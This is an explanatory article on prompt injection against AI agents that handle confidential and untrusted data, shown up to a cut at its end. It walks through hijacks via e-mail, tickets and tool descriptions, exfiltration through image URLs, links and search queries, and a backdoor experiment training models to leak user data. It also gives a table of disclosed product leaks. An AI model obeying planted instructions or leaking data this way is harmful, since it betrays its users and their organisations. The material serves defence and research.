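# Prompt injection against AI agents that handle both confidential and untrusted data

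## Agents, private data and text written by strangers

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. The attacker writes text that the model will read, and the model treats part of it as an instruction. With a chatbot, the result may be only a silly answer. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can open files, send mail or spend money, so the same mistake can make it do things its user never asked for, using the user's own permissions. Ordinary office work routinely exposes agents to this risk, because they have to read mail from outside the company and use the company's own files to answer it.

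### The agent loop

Michael Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the loop runs in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Ordinary software around the model, often called the harness, first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a list of tools the model may ask for, and the user's request. The prompt is then converted into a sequence of tokens, which are integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model produces more tokens, which are translated back into text. This text is either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a request to do something such as open a file.

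The model cannot open the file itself, so the harness opens it, appends the contents to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a message for the user with no further tool calls. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Everything the model sees at one step is its context. Appending to the context matters for security because earlier content can remain there for many steps. Each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one, which lets the provider reuse earlier computation. A web page that the agent opened at step three is therefore still there at step thirty, along with whatever the agent has opened since, unless the harness has condensed the conversation to save room. Items in the starting prompt have a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order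 of priority) that indicates how much weight their content should have. But nothing in the loop itself prevents the model from acting on a line in a file as though the user had typed it.

### A clerk, an invoice and a salary file

Suppose a clerk in a company's accounts office asks an agent to check a supplier's invoice e-mail against the budget and reply to the supplier. The agent has the clerk's access rights. Because the clerk also runs the payroll, the agent can open the salary file and make payments from the company's account, though it doesn't need to do either for this task.

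| Item | Who wrote it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The company's IT staff | IT staff and the clerk |
| Request to the agent | The clerk | The accounts office |
| Invoice e-mail | The supplier, or someone posing as the supplier | The supplier and the accounts office |
| Budget | The finance director | The accounts office |
| Salary file | The personnel office | The personnel office and the clerk |
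| Reply | The agent | The supplier and the accounts office |
| Payment order, if any | The agent | The accounts office, the bank and the payee |

This is mixed-confidentiality data, meaning that the items in one task have different permitted readers. The clerk may read every row, but the supplier may read only the invoice, the reply and the details of any payment that arrives. So it makes little sense to ask whether the agent's context as a whole is confidential, since the answer depends on who is reading it.

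Normally, the model requests the supplier's e-mail and then the budget, and the harness fetches them. The model compares the two, calls the mail tool to send a reply and reports to the clerk that the job is done. It does not open the salary file. Even so, when the agent writes its reply to the supplier, the supplier's words and the company's budget are in the same sequence of tokens. The reply also necessarily reveals a little about the budget, since an approval shows the supplier that there was enough money.

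### Direct and indirect injection

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) divides the attacks by who supplies the malicious text. In direct prompt injection, the person using the model types it deliberately. This includes jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its safety rules. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in an outside source, such as an e-mail, which the model retrieves while doing a legitimate task for an innocent user. The clerk in the example types nothing malicious and may never see the injected line.

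The programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, was given a passage to translate and instead followed an instruction inside it. Willison (2025) credits the term to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had used it on 13 May 2022, although Willison himself usually gets the credit. The flaw had been found by 3 May, when Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI, according to the company's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*.

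Willison used "prompt injection" narrowly, to mean combining trusted instructions and untrusted text in one prompt. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) complained that people hear the term and guess that it means putting a bad prompt into a chatbot. He considers that jailbreaking, which he treats as separate, whereas Shi and colleagues count jailbreaks as direct injection. The disagreement matters little for agents, because an e-mail with planted instructions is prompt injection under either definition.

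Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) named the indirect form and gave it its first systematic treatment in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues built mock applications on OpenAI's models, with tools for web search, reading and sending email, an address book and stored notes. They fed these applications prepared content so that no request reached a real system. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, and GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code. Planted instructions steered the mock applications and Bing Chat, and in most cases the effect lasted for the rest of the conversation. The attacker often needed only to state a goal, and the model worked out the steps. Injections against Copilot worked in small examples but were much less effective in larger programs.

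Greshake and colleagues also listed possible harms, including data theft, fraud, malware, intrusion, doctored summaries and services that stop working. Their demonstrations show that these attacks were possible in early 2023, but give little indication of how often they would succeed.

### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack that has affected websites for nearly thirty years. Programs use the SQL language to send commands to a database. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed, so a visitor who types the right punctuation can end the data field early and add their own command, which the database then runs. Prompt injection looks like the same mistake, since a developer pastes a stranger's text beneath an instruction and sends both to the model.

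Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the command with placeholders and supplies the values separately, so the database treats the values only as data and nothing in them can alter the command. If a visitor types an entire command into the name field, the database looks for a person with that name. SQL injection still occurs because developers sometimes forget to use parameterised queries.

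In 2022 Willison hoped for a model with one input for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already had separate inputs, but it was still vulnerable to injection through the data. By April 2023 Willison had added a note to his post, in which he wrote that the idea was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the current architecture of language models.

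*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, is the fullest official statement of the problem. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads people with a background in web security to misunderstand prompt injection. A database executes instructions but only stores or looks up data. In a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". The model predicts how the sequence so far continues. A developer can put a heading above an invoice that marks it as data, but the heading is more text in the same sequence. It makes an attack less likely to work but does not create an enforced boundary. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a fix like the one for SQL injection.

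Models have some ability to tell instructions from data, though Shi and colleagues write that current models do not do so perfectly. Developers can train them to do it better, but training doesn't guarantee the behavior, and an attacker can look for exceptions. Ordinary safety training doesn't solve the problem either. A model that never produces hateful text may still forward somebody's mailbox to a stranger, because forwarding mail is a normal request.

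David C prefers another idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program whose privileges can be exploited by someone who lacks them. The clerk's agent fits this description because it can open the budget and the salary file, while the supplier can open neither but can write to the agent. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises designers to assume that the confusion will sometimes happen and to limit the harm it can do. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, it may not be a good use for a language model.

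### What the attacker can and cannot do

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can affect and what counts as success. Published threat models for indirect injection largely agree. In *AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents, the attacker can write or influence retrieved documents and tool outputs but cannot edit the developer's instructions or the code around the model, and the user's request is harmless. *CounterSteer* (2026), which proposes a defence, also assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the user's message, the tool descriptions or the machines that run the model. Under these assumptions, a malicious supplier in the invoice example controls only the e-mail.

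These limits make experiments cleaner, but real deployments do not always observe them. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Bolin notes that an MCP server can change its list of tools mid-conversation. An outsider who runs such a server can also influence the tool descriptions. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), a study of a simulated banking agent, assumes that users do not paste in prompts from untrusted sources, but Greshake and colleagues had already listed tricking people into doing so as an attack method.

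Shi and colleagues write the central case as a formula:

y = M(combine(x_user, d_priv, x_adv))

Here M is the model, y is its output, x_user is the user's request, d_priv is the private data in the context, and x_adv is the attacker's text. The last three all go into one prompt. The attack scores 1 if y contains a particular tool call, f_target(d_priv), that sends the private data to the attacker in the correct format, and 0 otherwise. The attacker does not know d_priv in advance and may not know the exact request either, so the best attack text is the one with the highest average score over all the private data and requests that might appear with it in the prompt.

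Because of that average, a supplier who wants the salary file doesn't need to know any salaries or how the clerk worded the request, and can easily guess that accounts offices ask agents to check invoices. A text that works on one accounts office may therefore work on many. Shi and colleagues say they worry most about such attacks, which take little effort and can be reused.

Stealing data is only one possible aim. *CounterSteer* ranks a call to a tool of the attacker's choosing as the most serious outcome, which in the example could be a payment that nobody asked for. The second most serious is a legitimate call with a changed detail, as when the agent sends the reply the clerk wanted but includes the attacker's content. If injected text ends up in some other call that the attacker was not aiming at, *CounterSteer* records this but does not count it as a compromise. *AgentSecBench* counts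 an attack as successful if the model reveals a planted secret, produces a marker phrase or selects a forbidden action. An "attack success rate" can therefore measure rather different things in different studies.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a rule of thumb for data theft by naming three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into fetching private data and sending it out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, because the attacker then has no data to steal, no way to instruct the agent, or no way to receive the data. Willison counts almost anything as external communication, including a request to load an image from a website.

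The clerk's agent has all three capabilities. The clerk probably can't give up any of them, because the task is to read an outsider's mail, consult a private document and reply. Locking away the salary file would be wise, since it would make a successful attack much less damaging, but the trifecta would remain because the budget is private too.

Willison said in his August 2025 talk that the trifecta is about stealing data, and that an agent whose tools can do damage without leaking anything has "a whole other set of problems". For example, if a line in the invoice e-mail gets the agent to use the payment tool to pay the wrong account, the company loses money even though the budget and the salaries stay secret. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives another example, in which a phishing e-mail causes a mail-monitoring agent to download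 malware.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to cover more of this. Its second property includes access to sensitive systems as well as private data, and its third is the ability to "change state or communicate externally", where changing state means altering something such as a bank balance. The payment tool therefore gives an agent the third property. Under the rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of the three properties in one session. A company that used Willison's list alone could block the agent's outgoing messages, conclude that the trifecta was gone, and still have an agent that follows payment instructions in e-mails.

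Meta's rule also does not prevent some harms, and Meta mentions that an agent's answer could still contain false information. The clerk's agent could falsely report that an inflated invoice is within budget without opening the salary file, paying anyone or sending anything to anyone outside.

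## How outside text gets in and takes over

To steer the clerk's agent, an attacker must first get text into its context. The most obvious way is to send an email, but agents also read customer records, code repositories, web pages, shared folders and the descriptions of their own tools. Outsiders can often add text to these sources without breaking into anything.

### Where strangers can write

Anyone who knows an e-mail address can send text to it. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports a public test of this route, in which strangers could e-mail an assistant called Fiu and try to make it reveal the contents of a secrets file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 e-mails, some of them fairly sophisticated, and the secret never leaked.

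That is a good result for the defender, but Fiu had an easier job than an accounts agent. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist prompt injection, and Irarrázaval suspects that smaller or less capable models would have done worse. Fiu's standing instructions also named the file it had to protect and barred it from replying to e-mails, although it was able to. The clerk's agent has to reply to strangers, and nobody can list in advance everything it should keep from them.

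Text from support tickets and web forms reaches an agent less directly. A visitor types a complaint into a form on a company's website, and software files it in the customer database. Days later, an employee asks an agent to summarise the open cases. The employee may think of the database as internal because only staff can open it, but strangers wrote some of its fields. In *SPA*, a proposed design for safer agents, Girrens and Wang (2026) include database records among the places where an attacker can plant text for an uncompromised tool to fetch.

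Programmers face the same problem on GitHub, a site that hosts code. Open-source projects there track problems in reports called issues, which outsiders can comment on. A programmer who asks an agent to read an issue and apply the recommended fix brings strangers' comments onto a machine that holds private files and passwords.

The owner of a web page can put anything on it, and visitors can often add reviews or comments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments, so people are already trying this outside the laboratory. A document that a colleague downloads or a partner adds to a shared folder can also contain instructions that the person who opens it never notices.

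### Why a checked tool can deliver unchecked text

Tool descriptions are part of the model's context, so whoever writes one can influence the model before the tool runs. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a demonstration by the company Invariant Labs, which hid instructions in the description of an MCP tool that looked like an ordinary data service. Researchers in Hong Kong and Shanghai used a malicious tool to hijack older versions of all six coding agents they tested, according to the Chinese news report *Claude Code被轻易攻破，仅需一个假工具* (凤凰网, 2026).

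A company can reduce this risk by auditing its connectors, the programs that link an agent to services such as GitHub or a mail server. Its engineers can read the code, verify who published it and stay on a version they have checked. But Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that "an audited connector isn't the same as audited data". An audit covers the program but not the text that passes through it, which is different every time. A GitHub connector can pass every malware check and still load a README, the introductory file of a code project, that contains an attacker's instructions. Likewise, the clerk's mail connector might be flawless and still deliver a malicious invoice.

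Even an audit of a tool can go out of date. A company that installs the tool on its own machines can keep the version it approved, but the operator of a hosted tool can change how it behaves at any time after the audit. Anthropic continuously reviews the connectors in its directory and advises customers to try any others on fake data first.

### The Alibaba Cloud responses

In December 2026, instructions to agents came from the operator of an official tool. Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud provider, publishes a command-line program that customers use to manage their servers. In its documentation, Alibaba Cloud recommends the program for AI agents, which it says can generate the commands and parse the results directly.

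The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes the case of a developer, posting as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX, who was using an agent in this way. After about an hour of ordinary queries, some calls returned a 7,153-byte block of English text written for the agent. It contained a request for the user's login name and e-mail address, the computer's public IP address, the address of the code repository, and the agent's name, model, task, operating instructions and list of tools. The developer's queries required none of this information, and he sent none of it.

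He then repeated the requests from a separate program, which confirmed that the server held a valid certificate for Alibaba's domain. The server returned the strange text only when a request carried the exact string the official tool uses to identify itself. Changing the version number in that string made the text disappear, according to 网易's *阿里云被曝CLI钓鱼提示词注入？* (2026), another report in Chinese. These checks suggested that the text came from Alibaba's own service, but they were run on one person's machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the result.

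The company confirmed in a statement on the social network Weibo on 2 December that it had sent the prompt. It said that a high rate of calls through an AI agent had triggered a policy against automated abuse, which blocked the requests and returned the prompt. The company said the aim was to distinguish suspicious automation from ordinary use, and that it would use the information only for security. It said it would now take such measures only on conclusive evidence of malicious use and would no longer send them as prompts.

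It is still unclear what triggered the text. The company blamed a high rate of requests, but the developer got the text from a single request with the right identifying string. One possibility, which The Hacker News raises but could not confirm, is that Alibaba's service still associated his setup with the many queries he had sent in the previous hour. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether any agent sent the data. Cornelißen (2026), in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection*, found no security notice and no confirmation that the promised change was in place.

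About 40 minutes before the developer's calls began to fail, James Kettle of the security company PortSwigger published the same text from a different source. He had been using an AI tool to look for flaws in a system whose owner pays people to report them, and the system had returned the text to the tool. Cornelißen notes that nobody has confirmed a connection.

Alibaba said its motive was defensive, but this was still indirect prompt injection. An agent that complied would have disclosed its user's details without asking. Cornelißen points out that limiting the agent to Alibaba's domain would not have helped, because the data would have gone to an address on that same domain.

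### When the user pastes the instruction

An agent has much less reason to distrust a request from its own user than a strange request in a tool's output. In an internal red-team exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher playing the part of an attacker sent an employee an e-mail that looked like a colleague asking for help. It included a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Most of the prompt read like routine work, but it also told the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. Over 25 runs of the same prompt, the agent sent the data out in 24.

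Anthropic classes this as direct injection because the instructions arrived through the user, although here the person typing was the victim.

The model's built-in defences were of little use because they are meant to detect departures from what the user wants, and the user had apparently asked for this. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. It thinks the attack could only have been stopped by limits outside the model, by blocking the outgoing connection and denying the agent access to the credentials file.

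The figure of 24 out of 25 measures how reliably one prompt worked once somebody had pasted it, not how many employees would fall for the e-mail. By contrast, the 6,000 e-mails to Fiu failed. The two tests differed in too many ways for a strict comparison, but one would expect a pasted prompt to succeed more often, since developers train models to give a user's words more weight than the contents of a message the agent has fetched.

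Anthropic's staff later shared the working prompt in Slack, the company's internal chat, to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Previously, someone had to be fooled into giving the prompt to an agent, but now agents could read it directly. The staff added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### A hijack in the accounts office

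Suppose that the supplier's invoice e-mail contains a line directing whoever handles it to include the salary file in the reply.

The hijack starts when the agent retrieves the e-mail as usual. The clerk wanted the agent to read this message and is allowed to open it, so an access check would not block the retrieval.

The whole e-mail then enters the context alongside the clerk's request, and only a label marks the extra line as tool output.

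Next the model chooses what to do. It would probably have opened just the budget, but with the extra line in its context, it may open the salary file as well. This change of plan is the hijack, and it is easy to miss because the agent can still do everything the clerk asked. It checks the budget and drafts a polite reply, but it also attaches the salary file.

Finally, the harness carries out the tool calls. The file server allows the read because the clerk has permission to read the salary file, and the mail server accepts the reply because it comes from the clerk's account. Both checks concern the clerk's permissions, and neither can take into account that a supplier's sentence led to the call. Anthropic notes that after a theft of this kind, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. The clerk sees a message that the invoice has been dealt with.

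### Why models obey

The attack works only if the model gives weight to the supplier's line even though it is labeled as tool output. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model works out who is speaking from how the text sounds and relies too little on the label. The model then treats a command on a web page as the user's if it reads like something a user would type.

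To test this, they built probes, which are measurements of a model's internal activity, to find out which role the model was assigning to a piece of text. The probes gave much the same readings for injected text as for genuine text from the role it imitated. The degree of confusion, measured before the model produced the first token of its answer, also predicted whether an attack would succeed. This timing suggests that much of the damage happens while the model is reading, before it has written any reasoning that a person could inspect, though the prediction alone doesn't prove that the confusion causes attacks to succeed.

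Role confusion cannot be the only cause, because in Anthropic's exercise the model correctly identified the text as coming from the user. It was wrong about who had written the text, and better labels for users and tools would not have corrected that mistake.

Another difficulty is that people often want an agent to act on what it reads. A programmer may ask it to follow the installation steps in a README or to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommends in a comment. If the model ignored every instruction in a tool result, it couldn't do these jobs. It has to decide whose instructions to follow, using details such as the name beside a comment.

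### Attacks that leave the plan alone

An attacker can also do harm without giving the agent any instruction. Girrens and Wang give the example of an invoice that contains the attacker's bank account number. An agent told to pay it can follow every step correctly and still send the money to the attacker. Human clerks fall for this fraud too. A sensible precaution is to compare the account number with the one the company has on file.

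That precaution works only if the agent can tell the company's record from the supplier's claim. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) showed that this ability is weak. The paper divides the data an agent reads into trusted data, which comes from the tool, and untrusted data, which an outsider can write. In an e-mail, the sender field filled in by the mail system is trusted and the body is untrusted. In agent data injection, the model misreads some of the outsider's text as trusted data.

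Choi and colleagues write the difference from an ordinary instruction attack in two lines:

Instruction injection: LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

Agent data injection: LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

Here I is the instructions, D_T the trusted data, D_U the untrusted data and D_A the attacker's text. The sign ‖ means that one text is embedded in another, and ≈ means that the model produces almost the same output in both cases. The left-hand sides are identical because in both attacks the attacker can write only in the untrusted data. In the first line, the model behaves as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions, and in the second, as if it were part of the trusted data from the tool.

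Suppose the clerk tells the agent to accept new bank details only from the finance director. Under this kind of attack, the agent reads a stranger's e-mail and mistakes part of it for a message from the director. It then changes the account because the clerk's rule tells it to accept the director's details.

Choi and colleagues found the weakness in products that people use. A review on a shopping page could make three web agents (Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser) click a button the attacker chose, such as one that buys a product. Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) mistook an outsider's comment for a maintainer's and ran the outsider's commands on the developer's machine. An attacker could also get the same three to accept a malicious code change without examining the real code. The web attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, which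 gives page elements random identifiers. The researchers reported the flaws to all the vendors before submitting the paper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged them, but Nanobrowser had not yet replied.

In one test, six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment, about data that an attacker had altered. The models returned the attacker's data in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks on structured records and 33.3% to 100% of attacks on web page data.

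A second test used complete agents in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks involving e-mail, banking, travel, chat and file storage. All the agents ran on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. With no added defence, 0.2% of 935 instruction attacks succeeded, against 49.1% of 108 data attacks. The researchers then added defences one at a time:

| Defence added to the agent | Data attacks that succeeded |
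|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Filter that scans incoming text for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| Second model that checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| Making a plan before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random tags on the names of data fields | 28.7% |
| Separate model, without tools, to read untrusted data | 25.0% |
| Separate model plus normal tracking of where data came from | 23.1% |
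| Rules that restrict each tool call | 22.2% |
| Separate model plus strict tracking of where data came from | 0% |

The filter caught 326 of the 935 instruction attacks and none of the data attacks, which contain no command to detect. The second model did little better, because the agent was still doing the user's task and its actions looked appropriate. Normal tracking would probably have done better if a programming error had not caused some data to lose its label.

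Instruction attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time and data attacks 49.1%, but this comparison is partly between familiar attacks and new ones. The instruction attacks came with AgentDojo, whereas the researchers wrote the data attacks for this study. New instruction attacks might have succeeded more often. The researchers also assume that the attacker knows how the agent's data is laid out, though they argue that attackers can usually find this out. Even so, a company that tested only with the standard instruction attacks would have concluded that the agent was almost immune to prompt injection, when about half of the data attacks succeeded.

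Strict tracking stopped every data attack in the test, but it also cut the agent's completion rate on tasks with no attack from 86.5% to 36.5%.

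## How confidential data leaves through the agent

The clerk's agent leaks a salary in three steps. It reads the salary file. It puts a salary in something it produces, such as an e-mail, a web address or its answer to the clerk. That output then reaches someone who has no right to see it. Blocking any one step prevents the leak, but there may be good reasons to allow all three in ordinary office work.

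### Three permitted events

As in the earlier hijack, the file server and the mail server check only the clerk's permissions, so they let the agent read the file and send the email. Writing down a salary is also harmless by itself, because the clerk might have asked for a list of salaries. The steps are harmful only in combination, which neither server checks.

In many attacks, the agent reads the private data because the user's task requires it. If a user asks for a summary of the morning's email, the agent has to open every message, so confidential messages enter its context alongside the attacker's. The attacker then only has to influence what the agent writes.

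Delivery is easy to overlook because the agent doesn't have to do it. The leak can be complete once the user's browser loads an image, a colleague clicks a link, or a stranger reads a public page. This may happen long after the agent reports that the job is done.

### The ways out

The most obvious way for an agent to leak data is by sending a message. In *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP*, the security company PromptArmor tested this with a sales assistant made with OpenAI's tool for building agents. A malicious entry in an online form caused the assistant to e-mail customer records to an attacker, and a safety check that relied on a language model failed to stop it. The company using the agent can compare an e-mail's recipient with the people it meant to write to.

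An agent can leak data even when it seems only to be fetching a web page. To fetch a page, the agent has to send the page's address to the server that hosts it, and an address can include extra text. Whoever runs the server can read that text in its log. Anthropic therefore limits the addresses that Claude's web tool may open. In July 2026, Willison (2026) described how a gap in those limits, found by Ayush Paul, exposed a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

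The server that receives the data can belong to a reputable company where the attacker has an account. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed an agent uploading a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account.

Search queries can also carry data, because the agent composes their text. A query normally goes to a search company, so mentioning an unannounced takeover in one is already a disclosure, though it does little for an attacker who cannot read the search company's records. The risk is greater when the attacker runs the service that receives the query. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment called BACK-REVEAL, in which researchers trained three models to look up stored information about a user and put it in a request to an attacker's retrieval service. The trigger for this behaviour worked more than 94%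 of the time. The researchers had tampered with the models' training instead of planting text for them to read, and the user profiles were invented, but a hijacked agent could use the same channel. In some products, the search tool will also open any web address the model gives it, so the distinction between searching and browsing hardly matters.

When the agent's answer contains a link, the user makes the web request by clicking it. *Trust No AI* (2024), a study of prompt injection, describes such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that came to light in February 2024. A phishing email caused Copilot to search the user's inbox and produce a link with the results hidden in it, and the data left the company only when the user clicked. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon dealt with a leak in its assistant Q for Business by no longer displaying links.

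An agent can also write the data somewhere the attacker can read it. Willison describes a demonstration by the security company Cato in June 2025 against the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes software for managing projects and support requests. An outsider filed a support ticket, and an employee's agent read it and copied internal data into the ticket, where the outsider could see it. A rule against contacting unfamiliar websites would not have prevented this, because the agent wrote only to the company's own ticket system.

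### Why displaying an answer can leak it

Suppose the clerk's agent had no mail tool or web access and could only read files and answer the clerk in a chat window. It would still have an outbound channel if the chat window displayed pictures.

The model's answer is plain text, which the chat program turns into a formatted page. A picture in that text is a web address, and the clerk's browser loads the picture by contacting the server at that address. If a hijacked model writes a salary into an address on the attacker's server, the browser sends the salary there as part of its request, and the attacker can read it in the server's log. The clerk doesn't click anything and may notice nothing odd, since the picture can be as small as a single pixel.

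A check on the agent's tool calls would miss this leak because the agent doesn't use a tool call to send the data out. The harness only passes an answer to the clerk, who is allowed to see salaries. The leak happens one step later, when ordinary software loads a picture the way it has for decades.

Websites can restrict the channel with a content security policy, which lists the servers the browser may load images and other material from. This allowlist protects the data only if an attacker can't receive anything through any address on it. Large products often permit dozens of addresses, including whole families of sites that belong to other companies or host material from the public.

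### Seven disclosed cases

Between May 2025 and the summer of 2026, security researchers published reports of leaks in seven widely used products. The dates in the table are publication dates.

| Product | Source of the planted text | Data the agent read | Outbound channel | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server, May 2025 | Issue in a public repository | Private repositories | Public proposal to change the code | Later controls cover part of the problem |
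| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak), June 2025 | E-mail from outside | Anything in Copilot's context | Image in the answer | Microsoft patched the service |
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | Enquiry form on a website | Customer records | Image in the answer | Salesforce restricted addresses and recovered a lapsed domain |
| Notion, September 2025 | Uploaded PDF | Client data | Search tool that opens addresses | Notion added detection, approvals and controls |
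| Superhuman, January 2026 | E-mail in the inbox | Dozens of other e-mails | Image in the answer, or web tool | Superhuman patched its products |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | File of instructions for the agent | Download links for company files | Images in a message to the user | The researchers suggested settings for administrators |
| Atlassian Rovo, 2026 | Uploaded file | Tickets and internal documents | Tool that opens addresses | No fix more than two months after the report |

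The outbound channel largely determined what each company could do about the leak.

### Images from trusted addresses

EchoLeak is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the account of its discoverers at Aim Labs. The attacker only had to e-mail an employee, who did not have to open the message. Copilot answers questions by searching the employee's mail, files and chats for relevant material, so the e-mail could stay in the mailbox until a question led Copilot to retrieve it. Instructions in the e-mail then made the model put private data in the address of an image. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, explains that a program such as Outlook or Teams fetched the image as soon as Copilot returned its answer.

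The attack got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, its restrictions on links in answers and its content security policy. Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including earlier conversation and files it had fetched. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim Labs knew, neither administrators' settings nor users' caution could have prevented the attack.

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first "zero-click" leak in a major AI application, meaning the victim need not do anything in particular. In earlier demonstrations, the victim had to direct the chatbot to the attacker's material, or the attacker could extract only certain data. Ravia also proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where text from an untrusted source makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Willison sees no need for the term, since models have never reliably distinguished between text from different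 sources. Still, it identifies something a defence could look for, since an outsider's e-mail should not determine what happens to internal files.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, according to Willison. Microsoft had fixed it by 11 June, when Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025) broke the news. Microsoft made the fix in the service itself, so customers had nothing to install. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability register, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

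A year later, the security company Varonis disclosed another leak in Copilot, in its search function for businesses. The Next Web reports that the leak, called SearchLeak, required the victim to click a link on a genuine microsoft.com address, after which an attacker could have taken e-mails, calendar entries and files. Microsoft states in *CVE-2026-42824* that it has fully mitigated the leak.

Salesforce sells software for keeping customer records, and Agentforce is its platform for agents that work with those records. The software can store enquiries from a form on a company's website as sales leads. Noma Security found that text typed into this form could hijack the agent when an employee later asked about the lead. The agent then put the e-mail addresses of other leads into the URL of an image.

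Salesforce had a content security policy, but the policy still trusted a domain whose registration had expired, so Noma registered the domain and received the data there. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Noma notified Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and that the flaw had a severity of 9.4. By 8 September, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, Salesforce had secured the domain again and begun to enforce a list of trusted addresses for the agent's output. The list is the more important repair because it applies to any address the model writes, while recovering the domain fixed only that one.

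The third image leak was in Superhuman, an e-mail program with a built-in assistant. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a test in which a user asked for a summary of recent mail, which included an unopened message with planted instructions. The assistant sent the full contents of several sensitive e-mails to a Google form that the testers controlled. Superhuman's policy allowed images from Google's document service, where anyone can set up a form to collect data. In another test, a single answer leaked parts of more than 40 e-mails.

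PromptArmor then found that blocking images would not have been enough, because the assistant's web tool could open any address. PromptArmor also tested two related products. Superhuman Go could read both the web page a user was viewing and the user's connected mailbox, and text on a review site caused it to leak a company's quarterly finances. The writing assistant Grammarly displayed images in the same insecure way, but PromptArmor judged the danger smaller because Grammarly's AI appeared to read only the open document and the user's questions. The AI would therefore seldom have had untrusted text and confidential data in its context together.

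PromptArmor reported the problem to Superhuman on the night of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features on Monday and deployed a first fix on Tuesday. It patched other parts of its products on 18 December and made further fixes on 11 January 2026, after PromptArmor reported more findings.

None of this closed the image channel. In April 2026, PromptArmor reported that OpenAI's Codex could leak a user's connected e-mail through an image, again to a Google form. OpenAI fixed that too. Developers have known about the channel for years, but they have to block it again in each new product, and a safe policy can become unsafe when a domain lapses or a trusted site adds a feature.

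### Tools that open web pages

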